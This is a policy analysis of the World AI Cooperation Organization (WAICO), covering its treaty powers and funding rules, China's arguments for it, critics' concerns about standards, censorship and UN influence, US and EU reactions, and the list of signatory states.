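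The second condition would rule out an offer of free computing power from a company that wanted its competitors removed from the matching platform. It would be much less effective against a company that offered to train officials from thirty countries on its own products, because the training would make AI more accessible, which is one of the organization's purposes, while also getting thirty governments used to the company's software. Magliveras mentions no ceiling on gifts, no duty to publish them, and no rule that a donor's home government must abstain when the Council votes on the gift. The financial regulations, which the Council must adopt, could still contain all three.

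The conditions may not apply to project income. Magliveras describes them as applying to contributions and assistance from outsiders, so a company that paid WAICO a fee for a service might not need the Council's approval.

Article 9 lets governments make extra contributions, and Magliveras presumes that this means only governments outside WAICO. If he is wrong, a rich member could, with the Council's agreement, pay far more than its assessed share. That would be quite normal. The IAEA, for example, finances much of its technical help to poorer countries from its members' voluntary contributions. But it would make the modest shares under the postal scale a poor guide to who was paying for WAICO.

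### Could WAICO make binding rules?

Magliveras does not describe any express power for WAICO to make AI rules that bind its members, or any power to demand information about AI systems, inspect a laboratory or data centre, or penalise a member. The only firm duties he identifies in the WAICO treaty concern running the organisation, chiefly paying for it, unlike the duties in the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

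The Council can nevertheless bind members on internal matters. If two thirds vote for a budget, a member that voted against it presumably still owes its share.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce "hard law norms, rules and procedures" for AI, which "could take the form of legally binding principles and guidelines" and would not need a new treaty. He presents this as a hypothetical and cites no article of the agreement to support it.

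There is some support for the idea that WAICO can adopt rules. Its Council can take decisions by a two-thirds vote, and Article 3 gives WAICO functions concerning governance rules and technical standards. International organisations can also have powers that their treaties never mention. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring a legal claim for injuries to its staff, although the Charter did not say so, because the UN needed that power to do its job. A lawyer for WAICO could similarly argue that it needs the power to adopt rules in order to coordinate its members' rules.

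This argument is weak, because states constantly coordinate through non-binding instruments such as recommendations, model laws and voluntary standards. The OECD's principles on AI are one example. The functions in Article 3 all fit this kind of coordination.

WAICO probably cannot bind its members by a vote. Organisations with that power usually have a clause granting it. The constitution of the World Health Organization, for example, lists the subjects on which its assembly may adopt binding regulations, such as quarantine, and allows any member to opt out within a set period. Governments fight over such clauses because they are agreeing to rules they have not seen. It is unlikely that 29 governments, many of them protective of their sovereignty, gave a new organisation this power by implication within a year of the first proposal. Chinese state television's assurance that WAICO would put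 no "unnecessary" limits on members' AI development also suggests that they did not. An express clause in one of the articles that Magliveras does not discuss would change this assessment, but he is unlikely to have left it out, since his commentary raises the possibility of binding rules.

WAICO could still help produce binding rules in more ordinary ways. Its members could use it to negotiate a separate treaty and then ratify it, as members of the International Labour Organization do with conventions on working conditions. A government without an AI law could also copy a WAICO guideline into its own legislation, which would then bind companies in that country.

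Contracts are probably the quickest route. WAICO will run projects and may receive money for them, and project agreements come with terms. A health ministry that accepts a diagnostic system through WAICO might have to store patient records in a particular format and buy compatible equipment for years afterwards. The ministry would take on these obligations by signing a contract, without a Council vote.

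## The case China and its supporters make

China's argument for WAICO is mainly about inequality between countries. No official has set out the whole of it in one place, but the speeches at WAIC in 2025 and 2026, the work of Chinese scholars and the remarks of supporters abroad fit together roughly like this:

1. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and skilled people, so they get most of the benefits of AI and write most of its rules.
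2. The forums where governments discuss those rules leave out most developing countries.
3. The UN includes everyone, but it moves slowly and has little money for AI.
4. Poorer countries most urgently need access to the technology and the skills to use it.
5. Willing states should therefore set up an organisation that any country can join, that respects its members' sovereignty, and that starts with access and training.

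### A few countries and a few companies

When Li Qiang proposed WAICO, he said that key resources and capabilities were in the hands of a few countries and enterprises, and that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into an "exclusive game" for them, according to Parwaz Radio's *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*. "Controls" presumably meant the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. A year later, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The argument on behalf of poorer countries therefore also serves a Chinese grievance, though it could still be right.

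Chinese scholars have made this argument in more detail. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, written with a team at Fudan University, warns that developing countries could go on supplying data, buying finished products and following other people's rules. In *分化的南方* (2026), Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan describe asymmetries in chips and computing power, in capital and models, in rules, and in influence over multilateral bodies. The asymmetry in rules explains why a voice in international forums matters even when the texts they produce aren't binding. A company in Togo that wants to sell software in Europe has to satisfy European law, whether or not anyone from Togo had a say in it.

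People with no stake in WAICO accept most of this. *Governance Gaps*, from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian research organisation, finds that most countries in the Global South are struggling to keep up and that power may become concentrated in a few countries and large companies. But it counts China among the leaders, along with the United States and Europe. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the 2026 conference that more than half of the world's AI researchers come from China.

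The premise that the technology is concentrated in a few countries therefore holds, and China is one of them. The argument still stands, because a country must have the technology before it can share it. But this means WAICO is an offer from one of the countries that have the technology, and only partly a union of countries that lack it.

### Who has a seat in the existing forums

The best figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that the UN set up in 2023. The group checked which of the 193 UN members had endorsed or taken part in each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, a GPAI ministerial declaration, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley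 and Seoul summits.

They found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven, 44 in one or two, and 31 in three or more.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
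| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The experts also found that only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were in all seven initiatives. One of the initiatives is a G7 statement, so no other country could have been in all seven. Dropping that statement would not change the figure of 118, because every G7 country is also in the other six initiatives.

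The sample's omissions matter much more. The experts left out regional initiatives, the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Including any of the three UN texts would have made nearly every country a participant. The experts also didn't count an African state as a participant just because the African Union belongs to the G20. The figures therefore measure exclusion from non-UN groups as of September 2024.

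Since then the UN has convened all 193 members for the first UN Dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Li complained about an exclusive game in July 2025, before the Dialogue existed, so his complaint was easier to defend than Xi's a year later. WAICO's supporters can still reply that a seat at a yearly discussion is worth less than a seat in a body whose members vote on a programme and a budget.

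China falls in the middle of these figures. It belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley declaration, so it had a place in at least two of the seven. Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, like China, are in the G20, so at least four of the 38 founding members that China counted in November 2026 were not among the 118. WAICO therefore includes at most 34 of the excluded countries, fewer than three in ten.

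### Why supporters don't leave it to the UN

Chinese officials hardly ever say in public that the UN is too slow, and discussion of its weaknesses comes from scholars instead. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), which the hosts released during the July conference, called for the UN to play "the central role" in global governance and backed both new UN bodies.

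Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), in *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程*, give the fullest account of the UN's weaknesses in governing AI. By mid-2025, 53 UN bodies were running 729 AI projects, with overlapping duties and no department in charge of them all. Most of what they produce is non-binding guidance. Because member states decide by consensus, they tend to avoid sensitive subjects and settle for the little that everyone can accept. The UN also depends on its members for money, staff and technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told a Security Council debate in 2025 that the United States, the richest member, opposed any attempt by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI.

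The UN's slow progress on funding for AI supports their case. Its expert group recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. In July 2026, Secretary-General Guterres was still promising recommendations for one.

Jiang and Jiang still want China to help strengthen the UN as the "main channel". They count initiatives outside it, such as those of the EU and the OECD, among the UN's problems because these compete for governments' attention. The same worry applies to WAICO, which is also outside the UN.

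Chatham House, a policy institute in London, blames both leading powers for the deadlock over global AI rules. In its view, the United States sees no reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. If that is right, China is partly responsible for the slowness its scholars complain about, at least on enforceable rules. But training and equipment don't require such inspections, and a group of willing states can probably arrange them faster than 193 states can.

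### AI as a "public good"

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A published proof is an example, and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, comes close. Most of the other things a poor country needs for AI don't come close. A chip can run only so many programs at once, and a course place given to an official from Laos can't also go to one from Togo.

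Chinese officials use the term more loosely, and in two ways. In 2025 Li said that AI itself should become "an international public good that benefits humanity", and that China would share its experience and "technological products", according to a news report carried by LINE Today. This expresses a wish that everyone be able to use the technology. In 2026 Xi spoke of China "providing international public goods relating to AI", and his examples were policies and institutions, including the 2023 Initiative, the UN resolution on capacity building and WAICO.

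Yao says China supplies such goods through multilateral rules and institutions, open-source models, and training by governments and companies. Yao also acknowledges the commercial benefit, describing open-source ecosystems as "a core advantage for Chinese enterprises going global". A free model can be useful to a ministry in Dakar and also good for its Chinese developer's business, but the developer can stop publishing new versions. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China mentions speculation that Chinese companies will do so as models become more expensive to train and more dangerous to release, though she reads Xi's speech as a sign that China isn't ready to give up open source yet.

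### "Extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit"

This phrase translates a six-character Chinese formula, *gongshang gongjian gongxiang*, which China made familiar through the Belt and Road, its programme of building infrastructure abroad. It means that the countries involved in a project should discuss it together, each contribute what they can (money, engineers, data, a site), and all share in the results. The conference chair listed it among WAICO's guiding principles.

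The formula is meant to contrast with a donor giving aid on its own terms and with a club writing rules for outsiders to adopt. It does not cover what happens if discussion ends in disagreement; in that case, WAICO's treaty provides for a two-thirds vote.

It also does not fit easily with the talk of public goods. Whether the other members are receiving WAICO from China or jointly building it will depend on who pays, who staffs the Secretariat and whose projects the Council approves.

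### Why sovereignty and development come first

Supporters use "sovereignty" to mean two different freedoms. One is freedom from political conditions. Yao argues that cooperation should never require a particular political system, regulatory model or set of values, or oblige a country to cut its ties with other suppliers. GPAI, by contrast, admitted only governments that endorsed the OECD's values. WAICO has no such test, which is a large part of its appeal to governments that the OECD's members regard as undemocratic, though a critic would call this a lack of standards.

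The other is freedom from technological dependence. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), in *"主权人工智能"在"全球南方"的兴起及中国的合作应对*, describe "sovereign AI" as a strategy in which the state balances industrial growth against security at home and seeks room to act independently abroad. They argue that it addresses real problems in the Global South, such as a lack of technology and little influence over rule-making. Their case studies are Brazil and Indonesia, which both signed the WAICO agreement.

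A country can have one of these freedoms without the other, as one of Yao's own examples shows. Yao credits Malaysia with Southeast Asia's first complete "sovereign" AI system, but the Malaysian company that runs its infrastructure uses Chinese chips and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Malaysia controls the data and can adapt the models. That control is valuable, but Malaysia still has to buy the next generation of chips from someone else. Yao recognizes the danger and writes that cooperation should help countries develop on their own "rather than create new forms of dependency".

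In *China's vision for global AI governance*, an article for CGTN, Xiao (2026) argues for putting development first because uses in health care, farming and disaster prevention are often more immediate for the Global South than debates about the most advanced models. Xiao is vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. The argument is plausible. A health minister with too few radiologists gains more this year from software that reads X-rays than from a declaration about systems that no one in the country builds. The minister still can't ignore the risks, because any faults in an imported model come with it.

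### What Tokayev wants from it

Kazakh President Tokayev is WAICO's most prominent foreign supporter. In Shanghai, he said no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI and called WAICO's creation "a decision of historic significance", according to Akorda's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published on the Kazakh presidency's website. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and a regional office for Central Asia. He also proposed a permanent expert platform on regulation, standards and ethics, an international network of AI schools, and common standards for testing and certifying AI systems.

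The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026) presents the offers as a bid to help write AI rules as well as build the technology at home. They illustrate the argument about exclusion, since a middle-sized country sees a new institution as a chance to get a seat early. But Tokayev also praised Xi lavishly and appealed for investors, "first of all, from China". His speech is good evidence that Kazakhstan's government wants WAICO to succeed, but weaker evidence that WAICO is a good idea, because he would have had reasons to praise it even if it were not.

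CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), as republished by Fudan, reports "widespread praise" for the organisation, but the experts it quotes were speakers at a forum that Fudan hosted. One of them, Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme, was more tentative than that description suggests. She said her side hoped "to be invited to participate", and that so far WAICO was mainly between countries.

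### Did Guterres endorse it?

Guterres (2026) gave WAICO half a sentence in the official text of *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*. He called Xi's 2023 Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership", then added "and WAICO is its natural development".

Guterres went on to say that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's quotation ended there. In his next sentence, he identified the table as the UN Dialogue, which "has now been built" according to the official text, or "is now being built" according to the automatic transcript of *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*. He asked the audience for "full support" for two UN projects, a network for AI training and the proposed global fund.

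Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told reporters that the four foreign speakers, including Guterres, had "extended warm congratulations" on the signing ceremony, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Neither version of Guterres's speech contains congratulations on the signing, though he may have offered them in private. His deputy spokesman didn't mention WAICO when summarising the speech and the meeting with Xi in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

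He attended the signing and called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". He also agreed almost completely with Xi's account of the problem, down to the phrase about historical injustice, but he looked to the UN to solve it. His remark about WAICO described its origins and did not recommend that any government join.

### Does WAICO follow from the diagnosis?

Others start from the same facts and reach the same conclusion as Guterres. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from a policy organisation of developing countries, finds that the spread of high-level AI events has marginalised many of those countries' priorities. It proposes to address this through the UN's Panel and Dialogue and the AI summits that follow India's. Supporters of WAICO therefore have to show that a new organisation would add something these forums can't.

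Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, argues in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that states can create binding obligations by treaty, while experts can only make recommendations and campaigners can only try to influence decisions. Huang also argues that the Global South would have real leverage over technologically advanced countries in an organisation where each state has an equal vote. Huang would start with a general convention and add stricter protocols as members agreed on them.

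Huang's is probably the strongest intellectual case for a body like WAICO, but Huang argues for a more powerful one, with binding safety standards, monitoring of compliance, a technology transfer fund paid for by the advanced members, and a shared pool of computing power. Magliveras describes none of these in the Agreement. The Agreement does give members equal votes, but these provide little leverage over countries that haven't joined, such as the United States.

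Xu (2025), in *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, an early commentary for CGTN, promised a compensation fund financed by a royalty on commercial AI revenue, a rapid response unit and votes for companies. None of these appears in what is known of the treaty, and it is unclear whether anyone in government ever planned them.

The remaining, more modest claim is that a standing organisation, open to all and free of political tests, can get useful technology to poorer countries sooner than the UN can. There is demand for this. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China's offers influence leaders of countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world, though she doubts that China would put equality above its own political preferences. Schaefer finds the offer "more attractive than most" of China's earlier attempts at such bodies and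 is waiting for a broader range of countries to sign.

The rest of the case depends on how WAICO operates in practice. Equal votes do not give members equal means to prepare proposals, and the known terms of the treaty do not specify how much training or equipment anyone must provide. Even ANKASAM's *China's WAICO Initiative* (2026), a sympathetic analysis from a Turkish think tank, says only that WAICO "can evolve into a multilateral platform over time" as more countries join. Tokayev's requests are an early test because they came publicly from a founding member and some, such as common certification standards, go beyond the training and projects that China now prioritizes.

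## The case critics make

Some critics expect WAICO to serve China's interests by spreading Chinese models, equipment and technical standards, making state control of information more respectable, and helping China win votes at the UN. Others expect it to do very little, because it has no real power over its members and no published budget, and the Western countries that lead in AI have not joined.

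Michael Caster, who runs the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, makes both arguments in one short piece. He thinks WAICO could help normalise China's approach to governing AI, but he also calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful". The piece appeared in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava.

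Caster's two statements are compatible, since WAICO could matter little now and more later. But they call for different responses. A government that fears WAICO's influence might join to dilute China's role or press other countries to stay out, while one that expects WAICO to achieve nothing can ignore it. Giving WAICO more power and money would satisfy critics who think it too weak but alarm those who think it too useful to China.

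### Influence through models and equipment

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) gives the fullest account of how WAICO could serve China. Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, two months before the signing. Basu argues that for years China gained influence abroad mainly by exporting infrastructure, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and that it is now also trying to change the norms and institutions that govern AI. The exports add to China's material power, and the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand its network of AI cooperation centres, which already includes centres with Laos and BRICS.

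Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls China's strategy "selective shaping", meaning that China concentrates on areas where it has an advantage, such as technical standards and training, and leaves the rest of AI governance alone. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, quotes Chandola and warns that countries adopting Chinese models and cloud services may come to depend on them. Once their programmers have learned the tools and their regulators have written rules around them, the choice can be harder to reverse than a treaty.

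This requires no formal rule. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes how developers abroad adapt an open Chinese model and build software around it. Their work spreads the model further and gives its maker free research. Zweifel-Keegan also suggests that adopters tie themselves to hardware requirements that China dictates. That is less convincing, because people commonly run Chinese open-weight models on American chips.

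Chinese models have spread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models, they processed 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the last week of June 2026, 78 per cent more than American models, according to India's World. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma. These measures are rough. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) gives Qwen nearly one billion downloads in total, and OpenRouter's customers don't represent the world's AI users.

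But most of this growth came before anyone had signed the Agreement. Indian companies are also turning to Chinese models to cut costs, although India has not joined WAICO. Price and openness seem enough to explain the spread. To show that WAICO makes a difference, critics would need to find that, once it is running, its members adopt Chinese systems faster than similar countries outside it (Kenya faster than Uganda, for example), and nobody can make that comparison yet.

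China may also weaken its own position by restricting access to its AI models. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download the weights of the companies' models. Restrictions would make the models less attractive abroad. But they could also make WAICO more important if China let members keep access that other countries lost. No official has suggested such an arrangement.

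Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told CEIAS she doubts that the companies China's AI ambitions depend on will have the money to keep going. Developers can't charge much for a model that anyone can download, and fierce competition in China drives prices down further.

### Could a WAICO standard bind a company or a buyer?

A technical standard describes how a product should work or how to test it. Companies can usually ignore one, and WAICO probably can't order its members to adopt any. A standard could still become hard to avoid in several ways.

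A national law that copied it would bind both local companies and foreign companies selling in that country, but it would not apply elsewhere unless other governments did the same.

Trade law could extend the influence of WAICO's standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. If WAICO's standards qualified as international standards, a WTO member could cite them to defend a rule that disadvantaged American products, and governments outside WAICO would have to explain why they weren't using them.

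WAICO's standards might not qualify under WTO law, which recognises only standardising bodies that are open to all WTO members. In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a regional agreement was not open enough because countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. WAICO's two-thirds vote on applicants is easier to win than consensus, but a lawyer challenging a WAICO standard would cite the tuna case. The rule also covers only goods. It would apply to a medical scanner with AI inside, but perhaps not to a model that a hospital rents over the internet.

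Public purchasing is a more likely route. A ministry can demand a WAICO format in its tenders, and a supplier that doesn't support it loses the contract. If every tender demands the format, a voluntary standard becomes nearly compulsory for companies that sell mainly to ministries. The WTO's rules on technical regulations don't cover what governments specify when they buy for themselves.

Standards can also spread through products. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, expects Chinese norms to spread "with infrastructure and model integration rather than through documents". AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, may be an example. Agents from different companies need a common way to identify themselves and pass on requests, and a protocol becomes more useful as more agents support it. India's World reports that China launched an initiative on trust and interoperability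 between agents at the July conference. The initiative competes with protocols that American companies such as Anthropic and Google have published for anyone to use.

SESEC represents European standards organisations in China. Its *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) leaves open whether WAICO will lead to "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". If WAICO issued a standard that closely followed a Chinese national one, and several other members then wrote it into their laws or tenders, that would be evidence of de facto adoption. WAICO is not known to have issued any standards so far.

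### State control of information

Human rights groups worry most about what Chinese standards contain. HRIC (2026), the monthly digital rights report of Human Rights in China, describes July 2026 research which found that China has built political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI. These standards treat content that departs from the Communist Party's account of events as a security risk. If WAICO's members aligned their safety standards with China's, they could adopt a definition of "safe" that includes political obedience, and their officials might see the change as a technical matter.

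HRIC also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. When HRIC asked the model to evaluate Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, or to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, it avoided the question and suggested another topic. It gave a detailed answer when asked to evaluate Donald Trump.

Users can sometimes remove such restrictions from an open-weight model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to answer questions that the original avoided. Retraining is much harder with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most ministries would have to rent the model and use it with its restrictions in place.

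Buying models from another country doesn't solve the whole problem. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten leading models, some of them from outside China. They refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive governments, compared with 14 per cent for more permissive countries, according to HRIC. One likely reason is that models learn from text that governments have censored.

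Caster is more concerned about diplomacy than software. In July China took a position paper to a UN meeting on cybersecurity, arguing that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology. Caster reads this as asking other countries to defer to state control of information. The wording allows other readings. European governments also talk about "digital sovereignty", but they mostly mean control over their own infrastructure and data, as The Next Web points out, rather than freedom from criticism by other governments.

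Basu shares much of this concern but also gives the best reply to it. Governments as different as Iran, India and Indonesia have shut down the internet or blocked content, mainly for domestic political reasons rather than to copy China. Many developing countries also see value in liberal norms and human rights safeguards. If this is right, WAICO could make censorship somewhat more respectable internationally, but governments that want to censor can already do so without it.

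The Agreement offers a small piece of evidence for the critics. Its four purposes, as Magliveras lists them, don't mention human rights, although the UN Charter, whose purposes WAICO promises to follow, does. A WAICO guideline that treats political content as a safety risk, or a WAICO course that teaches officials how to filter it, would be much stronger evidence, but no one has reported either.

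### Votes at the United Nations

Basu expects China to use WAICO to build an early consensus on AI questions and then coordinate positions at the UN. Blablová thinks WAICO could give China "a standing constituency". Kapoor and Saad, two Indian analysts, predict that China will use it to influence international AI governance. In *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine describes WAICO as a tool for coordinating developing countries around China's vision.

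China and Zambia already chair a larger group for this purpose, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, made up of eighty countries and UN entities. WAICO's 38 signatories would also fall far short of the 97 votes needed for a simple majority when all 193 UN members vote. But WAICO could help its members coordinate more regularly. A permanent Secretariat could draft texts for them, and they could settle their positions at a yearly Council meeting before a vote in New York.

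Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. By the end of July, at least 37 governments, China's included, had signed the Agreement. Their signatures show interest in the organisation but are weak evidence of how they will vote on censorship or human rights.

Basu would have a strong case if members that used to abstain on a disputed UN text began voting with China after discussing it in WAICO. A unanimous resolution on AI training would not support Basu's case, because almost every government supports such resolutions anyway. So far, no one has pointed to a UN vote that WAICO changed, and its Council is not known to have met.

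### The expectation that WAICO will do little

Blablová describes WAICO as "an institutionalized container" for AI activities that China already carries out with individual countries. She thinks WAICO's vagueness fits the way China has announced other initiatives in recent years. *South-South cooperation*, an analysis by the German consultancy Sinolytics, lists several such activities, all of which began without WAICO: a centre that is helping Laos develop its own language model, a laboratory that helped Malaysia build one that follows Islamic law, and a joint laboratory with Brazil.

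Xi's promises at the July conference don't depend on the new organization either. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. He also announced AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. China could do all of this through its existing ministries and partners.

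WAICO also has no direct power over the leading AI companies, many of which are American. Magliveras argues that the world needs global rules for AI, largely because private companies do most of the development. WAICO's members could set conditions for selling in their own markets, but they can't inspect a laboratory in California or make its owner share a model.

Caster responds in CEIAS's collection that institutions also matter because they bring governments together, train officials and build lasting networks, which gradually shapes what people accept as good practice. WAICO wouldn't have to replace the UN or the OECD to have this effect. The absence of Western governments is a serious weakness for a body that writes global rules, but it matters much less if the body runs courses.

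Some Indian commentators take the possibility seriously enough to question their government's caution. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warns that India could lose influence over international norms by standing aside while others form alliances. That loss would matter only if WAICO produced norms that other countries followed.

India's World proposes three tests of whether WAICO will matter: whether it gets lasting funding, whether its work shapes national AI strategies, and whether members treat it as more than a vehicle for China. A project between two members other than China, such as Mozambique adopting a health system built in Brazil with WAICO's help, would be especially good evidence that WAICO matters, because China's existing partnerships would not produce such a project. Blablová will have been right if WAICO's projects in 2027 are mostly Chinese programmes with a new label.

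The evidence so far supports her view, but only slightly. WAICO has two known domestic approvals, no publicly named head and no published budget or project, but a successful organisation might look much the same less than five months after its signing.

Blablová's position also explains how both groups of critics could be partly right. WAICO might add very little as an organisation and still help China gain partners and create opportunities for Chinese companies. On present evidence, this is the most plausible of the critics' views. It implies that governments worried about Chinese influence should pay more attention to the price and quality of the alternatives than to WAICO.

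### What the United States has said

The US government set out its general position in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published three days before Li Qiang proposed WAICO in a July 2025 speech. One of the plan's goals is to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". In it, the administration objects to international efforts that promote "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or that Chinese companies have influenced to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan recommends using the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "counter authoritarian influence", as Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race* notes.

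The same plan calls on the United States to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". So the administration can't object in principle to a state spreading its own technology and standards, only to China doing so. A critic can defend that distinction by pointing to the censorship built into Chinese standards.

American officials have since rejected international control of AI several times. Michael Kratsios, who had already done so at the UN Security Council, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks,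 deepfakes and threats to infrastructure (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). President Trump again rejected global regulation in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

These statements don't fit WAICO well, because it has no known power to regulate anyone. The closest thing to a direct American response is a draft State Department letter that Reuters saw in August and described in a report carried by TechCentral. The letter was meant for 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. Some of them also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. In the draft, the department writes that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warns that countries can't combine Pax Silica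 with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it.

The draft letter does not mention China or WAICO, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways". The official doubted that a country could be a trusted partner while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. The State Department declined to comment on the draft, and The Next Web reported later in August that the department had still not sent the letter.

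An undated draft and an anonymous remark show what some officials wanted, which may not be settled policy. They suggest that those officials feared WAICO's influence, since the officials would have had little reason to warn 35 governments about an organisation they expected to fail. But their fear isn't evidence that WAICO has influence, and the reported passages don't identify anything harmful it has done.

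The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a statement by the G20's innovation ministers on 2 September as the beginning of a US government response to the organization. China also agreed to that statement, which makes it an unusual rival to a Chinese-led body.

### What the European Union has said

The EU made its main statement of the summer at the first UN Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, about ten days before the signing in Shanghai. The statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), does not mention WAICO. It supports the UN Panel and Dialogue, bases the EU's approach on international human rights law, and calls for companies, researchers and civil society to take part in governing AI alongside governments.

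WAICO differs from this in that only governments sit on its Council and its listed purposes don't include human rights. These differences give the EU grounds to criticise WAICO, but they don't amount to an official EU position on it.

China has apparently invited the European Commission to join anyway. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026) says the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur reported the invitation in October, citing unnamed sources. Only states can be members, but the Council can grant observer status to intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC. There is no public record of a reply from the Commission.

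Caster wants Europe to treat the membership of Serbia, an EU candidate, as a "wake-up call". The Serbian government gave scientific cooperation, shared experience and joint research projects as its reasons for taking part, according to Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026). These reasons don't rule out the critics' concern, since a government would be unlikely to announce that it was joining an organisation to weaken human rights. A better test will come if Serbia has to choose between a WAICO standard and the EU's AI Act, which it would have to adopt to join the EU.

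## Who joined, who stayed out and how much China controls

Serbia is one of four European signatories, or one of three if Russia counts as Asian. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named only five foreign countries when it reported the first 29 signatures. The most complete list comes from SESEC.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
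| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

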